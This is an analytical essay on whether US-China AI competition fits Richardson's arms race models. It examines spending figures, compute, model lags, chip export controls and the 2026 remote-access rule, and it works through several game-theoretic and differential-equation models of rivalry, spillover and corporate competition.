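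The closest Chinese equivalents, Alibaba and Tencent, spent 131.9 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in the same quarter, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan of this, so Tencent spent about 81.4 billion. Alibaba's spending rose 60 per cent from a year earlier and Tencent's rose 527 per cent, according to 中财网's *阿里腾讯字节加码算力投入 国产基础设施迎订单高峰* (2026). Their combined spending nearly tripled, but the four American companies still spent almost eleven times as much. The Chinese figure excludes ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok, which is also adding data centres.

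### What the spending figures miss

Capital spending is a rough guide to how much AI equipment a company gains. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four American companies build data centres abroad. Prices also change. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba attributed part of its increase to more expensive chip components. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the same equipment to be much cheaper by 2028. If he is right, a company could then spend less and still add more computing power.

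The timing of payments and deliveries also makes quarterly spending hard to interpret. Tencent's cash payments for equipment rose 257 per cent to 63.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, less than half the growth rate of its total capital spending. Its managers said that advance payments had been abnormally high for two quarters, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), a report on Alibaba's and Tencent's earnings calls. Between the second and third quarters, Alibaba's spending fell by about a quarter while the American total rose by 22 per cent. The difference probably reflects delivery dates rather than one country's reaction to the other.

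Long-term commitments are even harder to compare. By the summer of 2026 the four American companies had promised to spend nearly $2.4 trillion in future years, according to 金融界's *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026). But some of the data centre leases run for 30 years, Meta's total includes consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences.

None of these figures includes government money. The largest known public sums went to chipmaking in general. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion, and in 2024 China gave the third phase of its national chip fund 344 billion yuan, then worth about $48 billion. Much of this money supports chips unrelated to AI, and Chinese local governments provide further support that outsiders find hard to total.

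### Compute and the lag between models

Neither government publishes a count of the AI chips installed in its country, so analysts estimate the number from chip sales, company announcements and electricity use. Some companies now describe their plans in gigawatts of power, but efficient chips do much more computing per gigawatt than older ones. Sean reported in *Alibaba Cloud* (2026) that Alibaba's 20-gigawatt plan may shrink until the company's own chips are ready.

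The United States has more compute than China. Scharre calls its advantage "massive" and attributes it partly to Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by a company that installs data centre equipment, argues that American export controls have widened the gap. The size of the gap depends partly on whether rented chips are counted by location or by user. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. Those chips would count towards Malaysia's total by location, but China's by user.

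A chip count also doesn't measure changes in how well companies use their chips. Tencent's managers said they could run models on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, and that these chips now produced far more output than they had imagined a year earlier. Running a trained model (inference) needs less advanced hardware than training one, so two countries could have similar compute for inference but very different amounts for training.

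Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones mostly fall between several months and a year. In November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Analysts usually measure the lag as the time between the release of a leading American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match its test scores. This leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released. The same lag can also mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. A country nine months behind would have an eighth of the leader's ability on a task if the best models' ability doubled every three months, but half if it doubled every nine months.

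The lag also partly measures spillover. Some Chinese developers use distillation, in which they train a model on answers from a more capable one. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to stop this have slowed Chinese development. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards. A longer lag may therefore mean that Chinese companies are copying less, even if their own research is going as well as before.

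### Military budgets and the adoption argument

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He used a test from Wallace, who thought that military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year and by more than 10 per cent in an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American defence budget for 2020 included $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7 per cent of the total. The four companies in the table above now spend $5 billion on capital projects every two or three days.

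Scharre has since repeated the argument in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, using a figure of about 1 per cent. He said senior officials are wrong to call AI their top priority, because they spend far more on the F-35 fighter. He also said the contest is over adopting AI. If American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, he argued, that lead hardly matters when the American military is five or even ten years behind American laboratories.

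For example, suppose that Chinese laboratories are nine months behind American ones, but the Chinese military takes four years to put a new capability into service and the American military takes five. Chinese forces would then have the capability three months before American forces.

The 1 per cent figure is weak evidence for 2026. It comes from an old estimate, and Scharre says the Pentagon doesn't have a good answer to how much it spends on AI. China publishes no comparable figure. A small share can also grow quickly, although at 1 per cent of the budget, even tripling AI spending in one year would add only two percentage points to the growth of the total budget.

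A budget share may also be the wrong test. A new technology can transform a military contest without raising its cost, as the *Dreadnought* did. This is more likely with AI because private companies pay for most of its development, and a ministry that buys access to a finished model pays only a fraction of what the model cost to create. Scharre accepts that including private spending would make the total much larger, but replies that most of it has nothing to do with weapons. That is a good reason not to call the private buildup an arms race, but the buildup could still matter for military power. Scharre himself expects countries to gain the most from civilian uses of AI, through economic growth.

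Scharre's argument that a lead of several months matters little also depends on militaries staying slow to adopt AI. Scharre (2026) wrote in March that the Pentagon's leaders had shown they were willing to disrupt its bureaucracy, and that its procedures for checking AI systems would have to catch up. If adoption took months instead of years, the laboratories' lead would matter much more. This may happen first in cyberwarfare, where Scharre expects the fastest adoption, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him.

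### Chip controls and China's own chips

The best-documented actions either country has taken against the other concern chips. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it restricted more kinds of equipment and extended the equipment licence requirement to 21 countries besides China and Macau, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

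The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, after protests from industry and allied countries. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It would now judge applications case by case, on conditions that included a sufficient supply of chips in the United States (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). But in its guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies with headquarters in China, wherever those companies operated.

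The United States would not have imposed these controls without a rival, because their main purpose is to limit what Chinese companies can obtain. But they are not a reaction in Richardson's sense, because they are meant to reduce what the rival has rather than increase what the United States has. They also have not followed Chinese progress closely. The United States eased them in January 2026, when Chinese models were already strong competitors, and the change suited American companies that wanted to sell chips.

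China's drive for domestic chips began before the controls. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for domestic production. The government would almost certainly have supported chipmaking without the decisions of 2022. The controls probably had more effect on customers, since Chinese technology companies had little reason to choose a weaker domestic chip while they could buy from Nvidia.

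Even for those companies, fear of being cut off is only one possible motive. Alibaba expects better margins with chips from its own unit, T-Head, than with purchased ones. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, although no export control stops them from buying Nvidia's. So some of what looks like a Chinese response to US policy is something large cloud companies do anyway.

### The response to DeepSeek

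On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as the best American models. A week later, as Nvidia's shares fell sharply, President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. This seems like a clear case of one country's progress spurring the other on.

The dates make it less clear that the United States was responding to R1. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and the AI Diffusion Rule came out about a week before R1. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, the day after R1 came out, too soon for it to have been a response. Officials and executives would have made these decisions without DeepSeek, though they already had China in mind when they made some of them.

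The American government did not respond steadily to DeepSeek after January 2025. In April it required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. It then dropped the Diffusion Rule, and in the summer it agreed to allow H20 sales again. An official who took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed could have argued for tightening them or for abandoning them.

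American companies later spent much more, but DeepSeek could have either raised or lowered their spending. Investors sold Nvidia's shares because R1 led them to think that good models might need fewer chips. If cheaper models instead led customers to use more AI, companies would have needed more data centres, even if DeepSeek had been an American company.

DeepSeek may have affected its Chinese competitors as much as it affected American companies. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba announced that it would spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. Alibaba may have been responding to DeepSeek, to the customers that R1 attracted to AI, or to the American companies' plans, but it probably started work on its own plan before R1's release.

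### The November 2026 rule

The controls still allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries until a new American rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while a large training cluster has tens of thousands. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to obtain a licence.

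The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

Without its rivalry with China, the United States would have had little reason for such a rule, but the rule's timing is harder to attribute to anything China had just done. Domestic politics may have decided the timing. The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill against remote access, and Morrison Foerster mentions that observers expected intense scrutiny from Congress over chips reaching China.

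China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither ministry named any countermeasures.

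Chinese companies described more concrete effects. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' unnamed sources, it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule could push Z.AI's delayed flagship into 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said changes in government computing policy might lead the company to lower its long-term building targets and total investment. Alibaba now expects cloud revenue to grow 30 to 45 per cent in its next financial year, while analysts had expected more than 50 per cent.

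Alibaba also plans to rely more on its own chips. It intends to start mass production of T-Head's next chip, the Zhenwu V900, in early 2027, and says it will then be able to train very large models on its own hardware. The rule may have made this plan more urgent, but Alibaba already had it before the rule. It unveiled the V900 in September, two months earlier, and its finance chief said that the company had always based its 2030 plans on T-Head's chips.

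Tencent's managers gave the most direct evidence of a reaction. They expect all Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips eventually, and they think the new American restrictions will speed this up by forcing everyone to concentrate on the domestic supply chain. The restrictions may therefore reduce Chinese investment in data centres for a year or two but increase investment in chipmaking. In that case, a researcher who looked only at data centre spending would wrongly conclude that China had backed down.

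### Telling a reaction from demand

AI spending has risen steeply in both the United States and China, but this does not show whether either country is reacting to the other, because growing demand for AI alone could explain both increases. Studies of military budgets had the same identification problem, but researchers studying AI have far fewer years of data, because heavy spending on generative AI began only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

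Executives in both countries mostly say they are spending to meet demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion would not be enough to meet customers' needs. Wu expects Alibaba's investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years, and the company's revenue from AI products has more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Tencent's president said that its new data centres were mainly for launching AI businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. The executives were speaking to investors, who want to hear about profits, but the same companies have reason to emphasise foreign competition when they ask a government for permits or subsidies.

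Both Chinese companies also expect their spending to fall after 2028, and neither made that forecast conditional on what American companies do. This suggests that they are not reacting strongly to American spending, unless cheaper chips let them keep adding compute on shrinking budgets.

Better evidence would include how much capacity customers have already reserved and how fully companies are using their existing data centres. Researchers could then estimate how much of the investment is due to customer demand, and check whether the rest rises after news of a rival country's progress. They would need to count government orders separately, because an army that rents computing power out of fear of a rival appears in a company's accounts as an ordinary customer.

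Researchers could also study how companies revise their spending plans after a surprisingly strong release by a competitor. If American companies raise their spending as much after a Chinese release as after one by an American competitor, they are probably reacting to competition in general. A larger increase after the Chinese release would suggest that the rivalry between the countries matters. Governments might also respond in ways that company budgets would not show.

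The November rule offers a rare test because it suddenly reduced what Chinese companies could expect to build, and the October plans show what American companies intended beforehand. American companies could now slow down if they had been investing to stay ahead of China, whereas their plans for 2027 should change little if they were investing to serve customers. However, the rule also affects their costs. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. American companies might therefore build less in 2027 simply because renting is cheaper.

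## Attempts to model AI competition with arms race equations

No one appears to have fitted an arms race model to data on AI investment, compute or capability in rival states. Since 2022 a few researchers have built models in which each side's AI effort depends on the other's, but they chose the numbers for illustration or used none. These models can show what would happen if rivals behaved in a certain way, but not how strongly the United States and China react to each other.

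The main obstacle is a lack of data. *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI and renewable energy, relates AI investment to model capability in the United States, China and the European Union using three annual observations for each, from 2023 to 2025. Richardson's equation for one country has three unknowns: its reaction coefficient k, its fatigue coefficient α and its grievance term g. Three annual figures give only two yearly changes, so infinitely many combinations of these unknowns would fit them perfectly, including one in which k is zero and all the growth comes from within the country.

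Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used a longer series, each country's share of the world's AI publications. China's share rose from 4.9 to 35.9 per cent, and the American share fell from 27.6 to 12.0 per cent. Hung ran 12 Granger tests between China, the United States, the European Union and India, and found limited evidence that past American shares help to predict China's. But shares must add up to 100 per cent, so when Chinese researchers publish more, the American share falls even if American researchers publish as much as before. Also, if the 12 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result almost half the time.

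### Investment that follows market share

*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race*, a preprint of September 2024, draws on both Richardson and economic models of technological competition. It simulates five countries month by month. Each has a development level p and an investment level q, which can range from 0 to 2. A country's return is

R = 10,000 × p × e^(1 − q), up to a limit of one billion

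and its market share M is its return divided by the total for all countries still competing. In most months, development grows according to

p(next month) = (1 + 0.1M + 0.05q) × p

Each month, a country's investment rises by a random amount that averages 0.2 if its market share is below 10 per cent, 0.1 if it is between 10 and 30 per cent, and zero if it is higher. A country therefore reacts to its rivals only through its market share, and because investment is capped, most of this reaction soon stops. The United States starts at 0.6, so at an average rise of 0.1 a month it would reach the maximum after 14 months of the 120-month simulation.

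In ten runs, the United States "dominated" every time, China nine times and Germany seven times. A country dominates if its return reaches one billion, and several can dominate in the same run, as all three did in six of the ten. The United States and China start with identical values, higher than everyone else's, so their strong results mostly reflect the starting assumptions. Any difference between the two comes from the random numbers.

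India and Russia never dominated, but that result depends on when the simulation stops. Russia's lowest final return in the ten runs was 182 million. A country that invests the maximum grows by at least 10 per cent a month, so even from there Russia would reach one billion within about 18 more months.

The preprint also concludes that countries may drop out if they fall too far behind, but this conclusion does not come from its simulation. In the code, a country can drop out only after making a loss, and even at maximum investment its return is about 50 times its cost, so no country can drop out.

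### Blocking a rival's growth

A state can also respond to a rival's AI programme by trying to obstruct it. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) include this response in a set of causal loop diagrams, where arrows show which quantities affect which others. They assume that a country's total computing speed determines its national power in AI, and they measure that power in zettaFLOPS, each equal to a billion trillion calculations a second.

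In one loop, adding AI chips creates a shortage of inputs such as electricity or water. The shortage prompts investment, but growth stalls if the new capacity arrives too late. In another loop, a rival's relative AI power makes a government feel threatened, so it puts more resources into AI, while the rival tries to cut off those resources. As an example of physical obstruction, Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

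Clancy and Naugle give no strengths for these effects and leave simulation to later work. Their growth curves are hypothetical, so the diagrams cannot show whether a race would settle down or escalate. Adding obstruction to Richardson's equations shows how much this depends on the numbers. Suppose that each unit of a rival's AI power destroys or blocks m units of a state's own AI power a year. The state's equation becomes

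dx/dt = (k − m)y − αx + g

and the rival's changes in the same way. Take two states with k = l = 0.5, α = β = 0.4 and grievances of 10, which without obstruction would be in a runaway race.

| Obstruction (m) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both grow without limit, and the gap between them closes |
| 0.5 | Each settles at 25 units, as if it had no rival |
| 1.0 | Any lead grows until one side has 25 units and the other has none |

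Moderate obstruction calms this race, while strong obstruction lets whichever side is ahead eliminate the other's AI power. We can't predict which will happen from a verbal argument that rivals will sabotage each other.

### Attackers and defenders in finance

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, come closest to Richardson's mathematics, but their rivals are cyberattackers and the financial institutions they target. Both sides use AI. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, place their equations in the same family as Richardson's and those of Intriligator and Brito. Let a be the attacker's capability and P the defender's stock of prevention, such as dangerous permissions it has withdrawn from AI agents. Then

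da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

Without prevention, the attacker's capability grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ. The coefficient θ measures how strongly prevention slows that growth. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate π, while each unit of the attacker's capability opens new weaknesses at rate ξ.

The equilibrium is at a = π/ξ and P = ln(μ/δ)/θ. If μ is greater than δ, it is a saddle point, as in Richardson's unstable race. The attacker's capability eventually shrinks towards zero on one side of a dividing line and grows without limit on the other. Intriligator and Brito similarly divided their plane of missile stocks into safe and dangerous regions.

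Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, π = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, which puts the equilibrium at a = 0.6 and P = 1.61. Solving the equations for a defender that starts with no prevention gives a threshold of a = 0.12. The defender can contain an attacker that starts at 0.10, but not one that starts at 0.15. Doubling ξ would lower the threshold to 0.06, and the defender could then contain neither attacker. Nagaraj and Lee say that nobody knows how fast offensive AI capability is growing, and that this growth rate determines which side of the threshold the system is on.

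The existence of a dividing line depends on the defender adding prevention at the same rate however dangerous the attacker becomes, not on these particular numbers. The defender might instead react as a state does in Richardson's equations, adding an extra ρa a year. If ρ is greater than ξ, then from any starting point prevention keeps growing and the attacker's capability eventually declines. A strong reaction would therefore contain the danger here, whereas it can drive a race between two states out of control.

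In a separate calculation, the attacker chooses how much capability to build. If prevention halves the harm from each unit of capability, the attacker builds half as much, so total harm falls to a quarter of its original level. This reduction in building is a form of deterrence, which Richardson's basic equations leave out. The figure of a quarter depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that cost rises with the square of capability. If it rose with the cube, harm would fall to about 35 per cent.

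*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), another model of cybersecurity, defines an "arms race ratio" as the increase in insecurity from one more unit of the attacker's AI, divided by the reduction from one more unit of the defender's. A ratio above one means that AI helps the attacker more at that moment. The ratio does not show whether either side will invest more because the other has.

### When rivals choose whether to race

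*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) starts from what states want. State i has AI capability m_i, its rival has m_j, and the state's security is

U = m_i − ψm_j

where ψ, the rivalry coefficient, measures how much the rival's capability hurts it. Work on safety slows the growth of capability, so both states cut it to the minimum.

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, looks like Richardson's k, but it has no effect on what a state does. A state cannot choose its rival's capability, so it gets the highest U from building as much as possible whether ψ is 0 or 10. The states neglect safety because the formula does not reward it, and they would do the same without a rival.

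In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that have a reason to slow down. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to increase its capability, at a speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed s. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

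A company's profit grows at rate u with its own capability and shrinks at rate v with its rival's. Suppose that the two companies are level with each other and with safety, and that the annual risk λ is constant whenever capability is ahead. They earn more by both keeping pace with safety than by both racing if

λ > (1 − s)(u − v)

If s is 0.5, u is 0.3 and v is 0.2, the risk must be above 5 per cent a year. At low risk, the companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The companies in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted the harm to everyone else, as a government might.

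Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide a new capability until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, model two states that accumulate knowledge and can respond to each other's past choices. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research. It then has a probability ν of making a discovery and a probability φ of causing an accident that costs each state λ. Its stock of knowledge A changes according to

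A(next period) = A + X + T

where X is 1 if it makes a discovery and T is any knowledge that the leader shares with it. Each of the leader's discoveries might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the loser.

Ordinary discoveries also pay. Each brings in b per period, which goes entirely to the leader if only it has the knowledge and is otherwise split equally. If each state values the next period's payoff at a fraction δ of this period's, a laggard with no hope of winning still gains from research when

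νδb / [2(1 − δ)] > 1 + φλ

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, ν is 0.4, δ is 0.95, b is 0.9 and φλ is 0.25. The left side is then 3.42 and the right side 1.25, so the laggard keeps researching however far behind it falls. It does so because it values the technology itself, though someone describing the race in words might easily mistake this motive for fear of the leader.

Stafford and Trager ask whether the leader could end the race by sharing older discoveries in return for the laggard giving up its own research. They base this deal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that promised not to build nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear technology. The table shows what each side prefers in the same example, if each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of producing transformative AI, which is worth 1 per period to the winner and −4 to the loser.

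| Leader's advantage | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Accepts the deal | Prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts the deal | Accepts the deal |
| 3 or more discoveries | Prefers to race | Accepts the deal |

The leader rejects the deal when it is so far ahead that the laggard is little threat. If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period, the two sides cannot agree at any distance, because the leader has less to fear from a race. A larger penalty can therefore make an agreement possible. Paying the laggard to stop would sometimes fail where sharing works, because the leader would pull further ahead until it no longer needed to pay.

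These results are useful counterexamples to the claims that a large lead always prevents a race and that higher stakes always make one harder to stop. But the finding that the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead comes entirely from the numbers Stafford and Trager chose. They also leave open how to measure a discovery in practice, so nobody can say whether the United States is one, two or ten discoveries ahead of China.

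## How AI capabilities differ from weapons stockpiles

Applying Richardson's equations to AI raises difficulties beyond measuring who is ahead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and changes quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it can teach us that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Richardson's equations can be useful in the same way, since most of these differences change a particular term and we can work out the effect. The worked examples that follow are original and use invented numbers, so they show how a mechanism works but not how large its effect is.

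### What the stock consists of

A battleship belongs to one navy and is useful mainly for war. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that the United States and China, in the AI plans they published in July 2025, both mistook AI for a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap, when the real competition is over industrial inputs.

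Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies because they keep improving, spread to most industries and need changes in other technologies before they deliver their full benefits. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that such technologies affect armies broadly and slowly, partly through the productivity of the whole economy. A country with a strong civilian industry in the technology should therefore gain the most.

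They tested this on electricity before and during the First World War. The Russian military subsidised electrical firms, trained scientists and pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on foreign transformers and measuring instruments, which it could not replace when the war cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt its messages, so the Germans knew its marching orders in detail. The Germans captured 100,000 men. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, and its best classes matched foreign ones. General backwardness is therefore less likely to explain its failure with electricity, though the test still covers only one technology and mainly two countries.

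If AI resembles electricity, a rival's AI capability today is a poor measure of the threat it poses, because the threat depends on how many engineers can adapt AI to logistics, intelligence and communications, and it may come late. Ding and Dafoe calculated that if AI follows electricity's pace, its full military effects will take until around the 2050s. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues instead that early drone warfare is already giving way to enormous drone forces, controlled by military AI models that rely on massive data centres. In that case, data centres are part of the arsenal, and a government that waited for the slow effects would react too late.

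One can answer the objection that AI is not a weapon by changing what the variables in the equations measure. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes conventional arms races, over forces that are ready to use, from latent ones, over resources such as chips, compute and talent. It classes the contest between the United States and China as mainly latent. Chips fit Richardson's x better than capability does, because only one owner can use a chip at a time and more chips cost more money. However, x then no longer measures what the rival fears. Military budgets already had this problem since, as Smith notes, spending is an input and countries differ in how much capability they get for it.

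AI also goes out of date quickly. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In Richardson's equations, obsolescence acts like an increase in the fatigue coefficient, α. If a stock loses 30 per cent of its value a year, α rises by 0.3. This makes the race more stable but no cheaper, because a state that settles at 100 units must replace 30 of them every year. But an overtaken model can still do everything it did before, so it loses more value in a contest for customers than in one for absolute ability.

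### Revenue and fatigue

Missiles cost money every year and earn none for the state that keeps them, which is why Richardson expected a large arsenal to slow further arming. AI has paying customers. Let r be the new capability that one unit of existing capability pays for in a year. The equation becomes

dx/dt = ky − (α − r)x + g

Suppose that α is 0.4 and r is 0.5 on both sides, and that neither side reacts to the other. Each side's capability then adds a net 0.1x a year to itself, so in the long run each grows by 10 per cent a year. This is the same rate as in the earlier unstable race with k = 0.5 and no revenue. If both sides begin with nothing and g is 10, the two cases follow identical paths. But in the self-financing case, neither side would slow down if the other stopped.

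Richardson's stability condition, that the product of the two sides' net fatigue coefficients exceeds kl, wrongly classifies this race as stable. Net fatigue, α − r, is −0.1 on each side, so the product is 0.01, while kl is zero. Stability also requires the sum of the two coefficients to be positive. Richardson could assume this because his coefficients were always positive.

Mutual reaction and self-financing growth have opposite effects when rivals start out unequal. If one has nothing and the other has 40 units, mutual reaction shrinks the gap to less than 3 units in three years, while self-financing growth widens it to 54. The gap in quarterly capital spending between the four large American companies and Alibaba and Tencent widened from roughly $107 billion to $190 billion in the year to autumn 2026. This is consistent with self-financing growth, but export controls could also have widened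 the gap by holding the Chinese companies back.

Revenue does not eliminate fatigue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an extraordinary demand for investment capital and shortages of AI chips and memory. Much of the money also comes from investors who expect revenue later, so r partly measures their confidence, which can fall suddenly. Shareholders may be the ones who tire of paying for AI, and they can stop sooner than taxpayers can. If r dropped from 0.5 to 0.3, net fatigue would be positive again and each side in the example would settle at 100 units.

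### Fear and imitation

One country's AI models can greatly help another build its own, while missiles offer little such help. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found that distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, built 10,750 bilingual examples from them, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a developer can pay for one expensive answer and then use it many times.

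Spillover of this kind helps only the side that is behind. If the laggard obtains a fraction s of the gap each year, its equation is

dx/dt = ky + s(y − x) − (α − r)x + g

The total effect of y is now k + s. A researcher who estimated it at 0.5 could not tell a country with a reaction coefficient of 0.5 and no spillover from one with a reaction coefficient of 0.1 and spillover of 0.4. Different policies would slow the two countries. Reassurance might calm a frightened rival but would not reduce copying. Better security at the leading companies would reduce copying but might increase the fear.

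Nobody has measured s for China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In the equation, spillover falls to zero as the laggard catches up, so copying alone cannot put it ahead.

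Copying also makes the test based on the gap unreliable. If the two self-financing rivals have a spillover of s = 1 a year and still no fear, the gap closes exactly as fast as in the race with k = 0.5. The leader's behaviour still differs. With 40 units against a rival with none, a leader that arms only out of fear and grievance at first cuts its stock by 6 units a year, because it faces no threat, while a self-financing leader adds 14. The leader's behaviour is therefore better evidence about fear than that of the country catching up, although most discussion of reactions in AI concerns the country catching up.

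The leader also has some control over s. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a company whose competitor trains on its model's answers. When the company can't reliably detect the copying, it can distil its own model and sell the distilled version. This works only if it can bring that version to market cheaply enough.

Spillover predates AI. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who studied the case, expects key ideas in AI to leak even from laboratories with security as tight as the project's. According to an article in Lawfare, weapons always spread to other countries that could build them, and AI will spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy. Cold War estimates of k may therefore also reflect some imitation, though probably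 much less than estimates for AI would.

### Companies and countries

Richardson's x and y are the arms levels of two states, but private companies do most AI development. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that this is one reason the arms race metaphor persists. The leading companies compete for market share in a nearly zero-sum game, and observers wrongly think the companies' home countries are competing in the same way, when both countries could gain from economic growth.

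Adding up companies can produce an apparent race between countries. Suppose that each of two countries has three AI companies. Every company has a fatigue coefficient of 0.4 and reacts to each of its five competitors with a coefficient of 0.1, whatever country they are in. Adding the equations for the three companies in one country gives

dX/dt = 0.3Y − 0.2X + 3g

where X and Y are the national totals. These totals follow Richardson's equations exactly, with a reaction coefficient of 0.3 and a fatigue coefficient of 0.2, and the race is unstable because 0.09 exceeds 0.04. No company cares about nationality, and no government has done anything.

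The foreign companies still matter in this example. Without them, each company would face only two competitors, and the total reaction of 0.2 would be too small to outweigh fatigue of 0.4. The national reaction coefficient therefore reflects a real effect, but that effect is commercial competition, so a government could not reduce it by convincing the other government of its peaceful aims.

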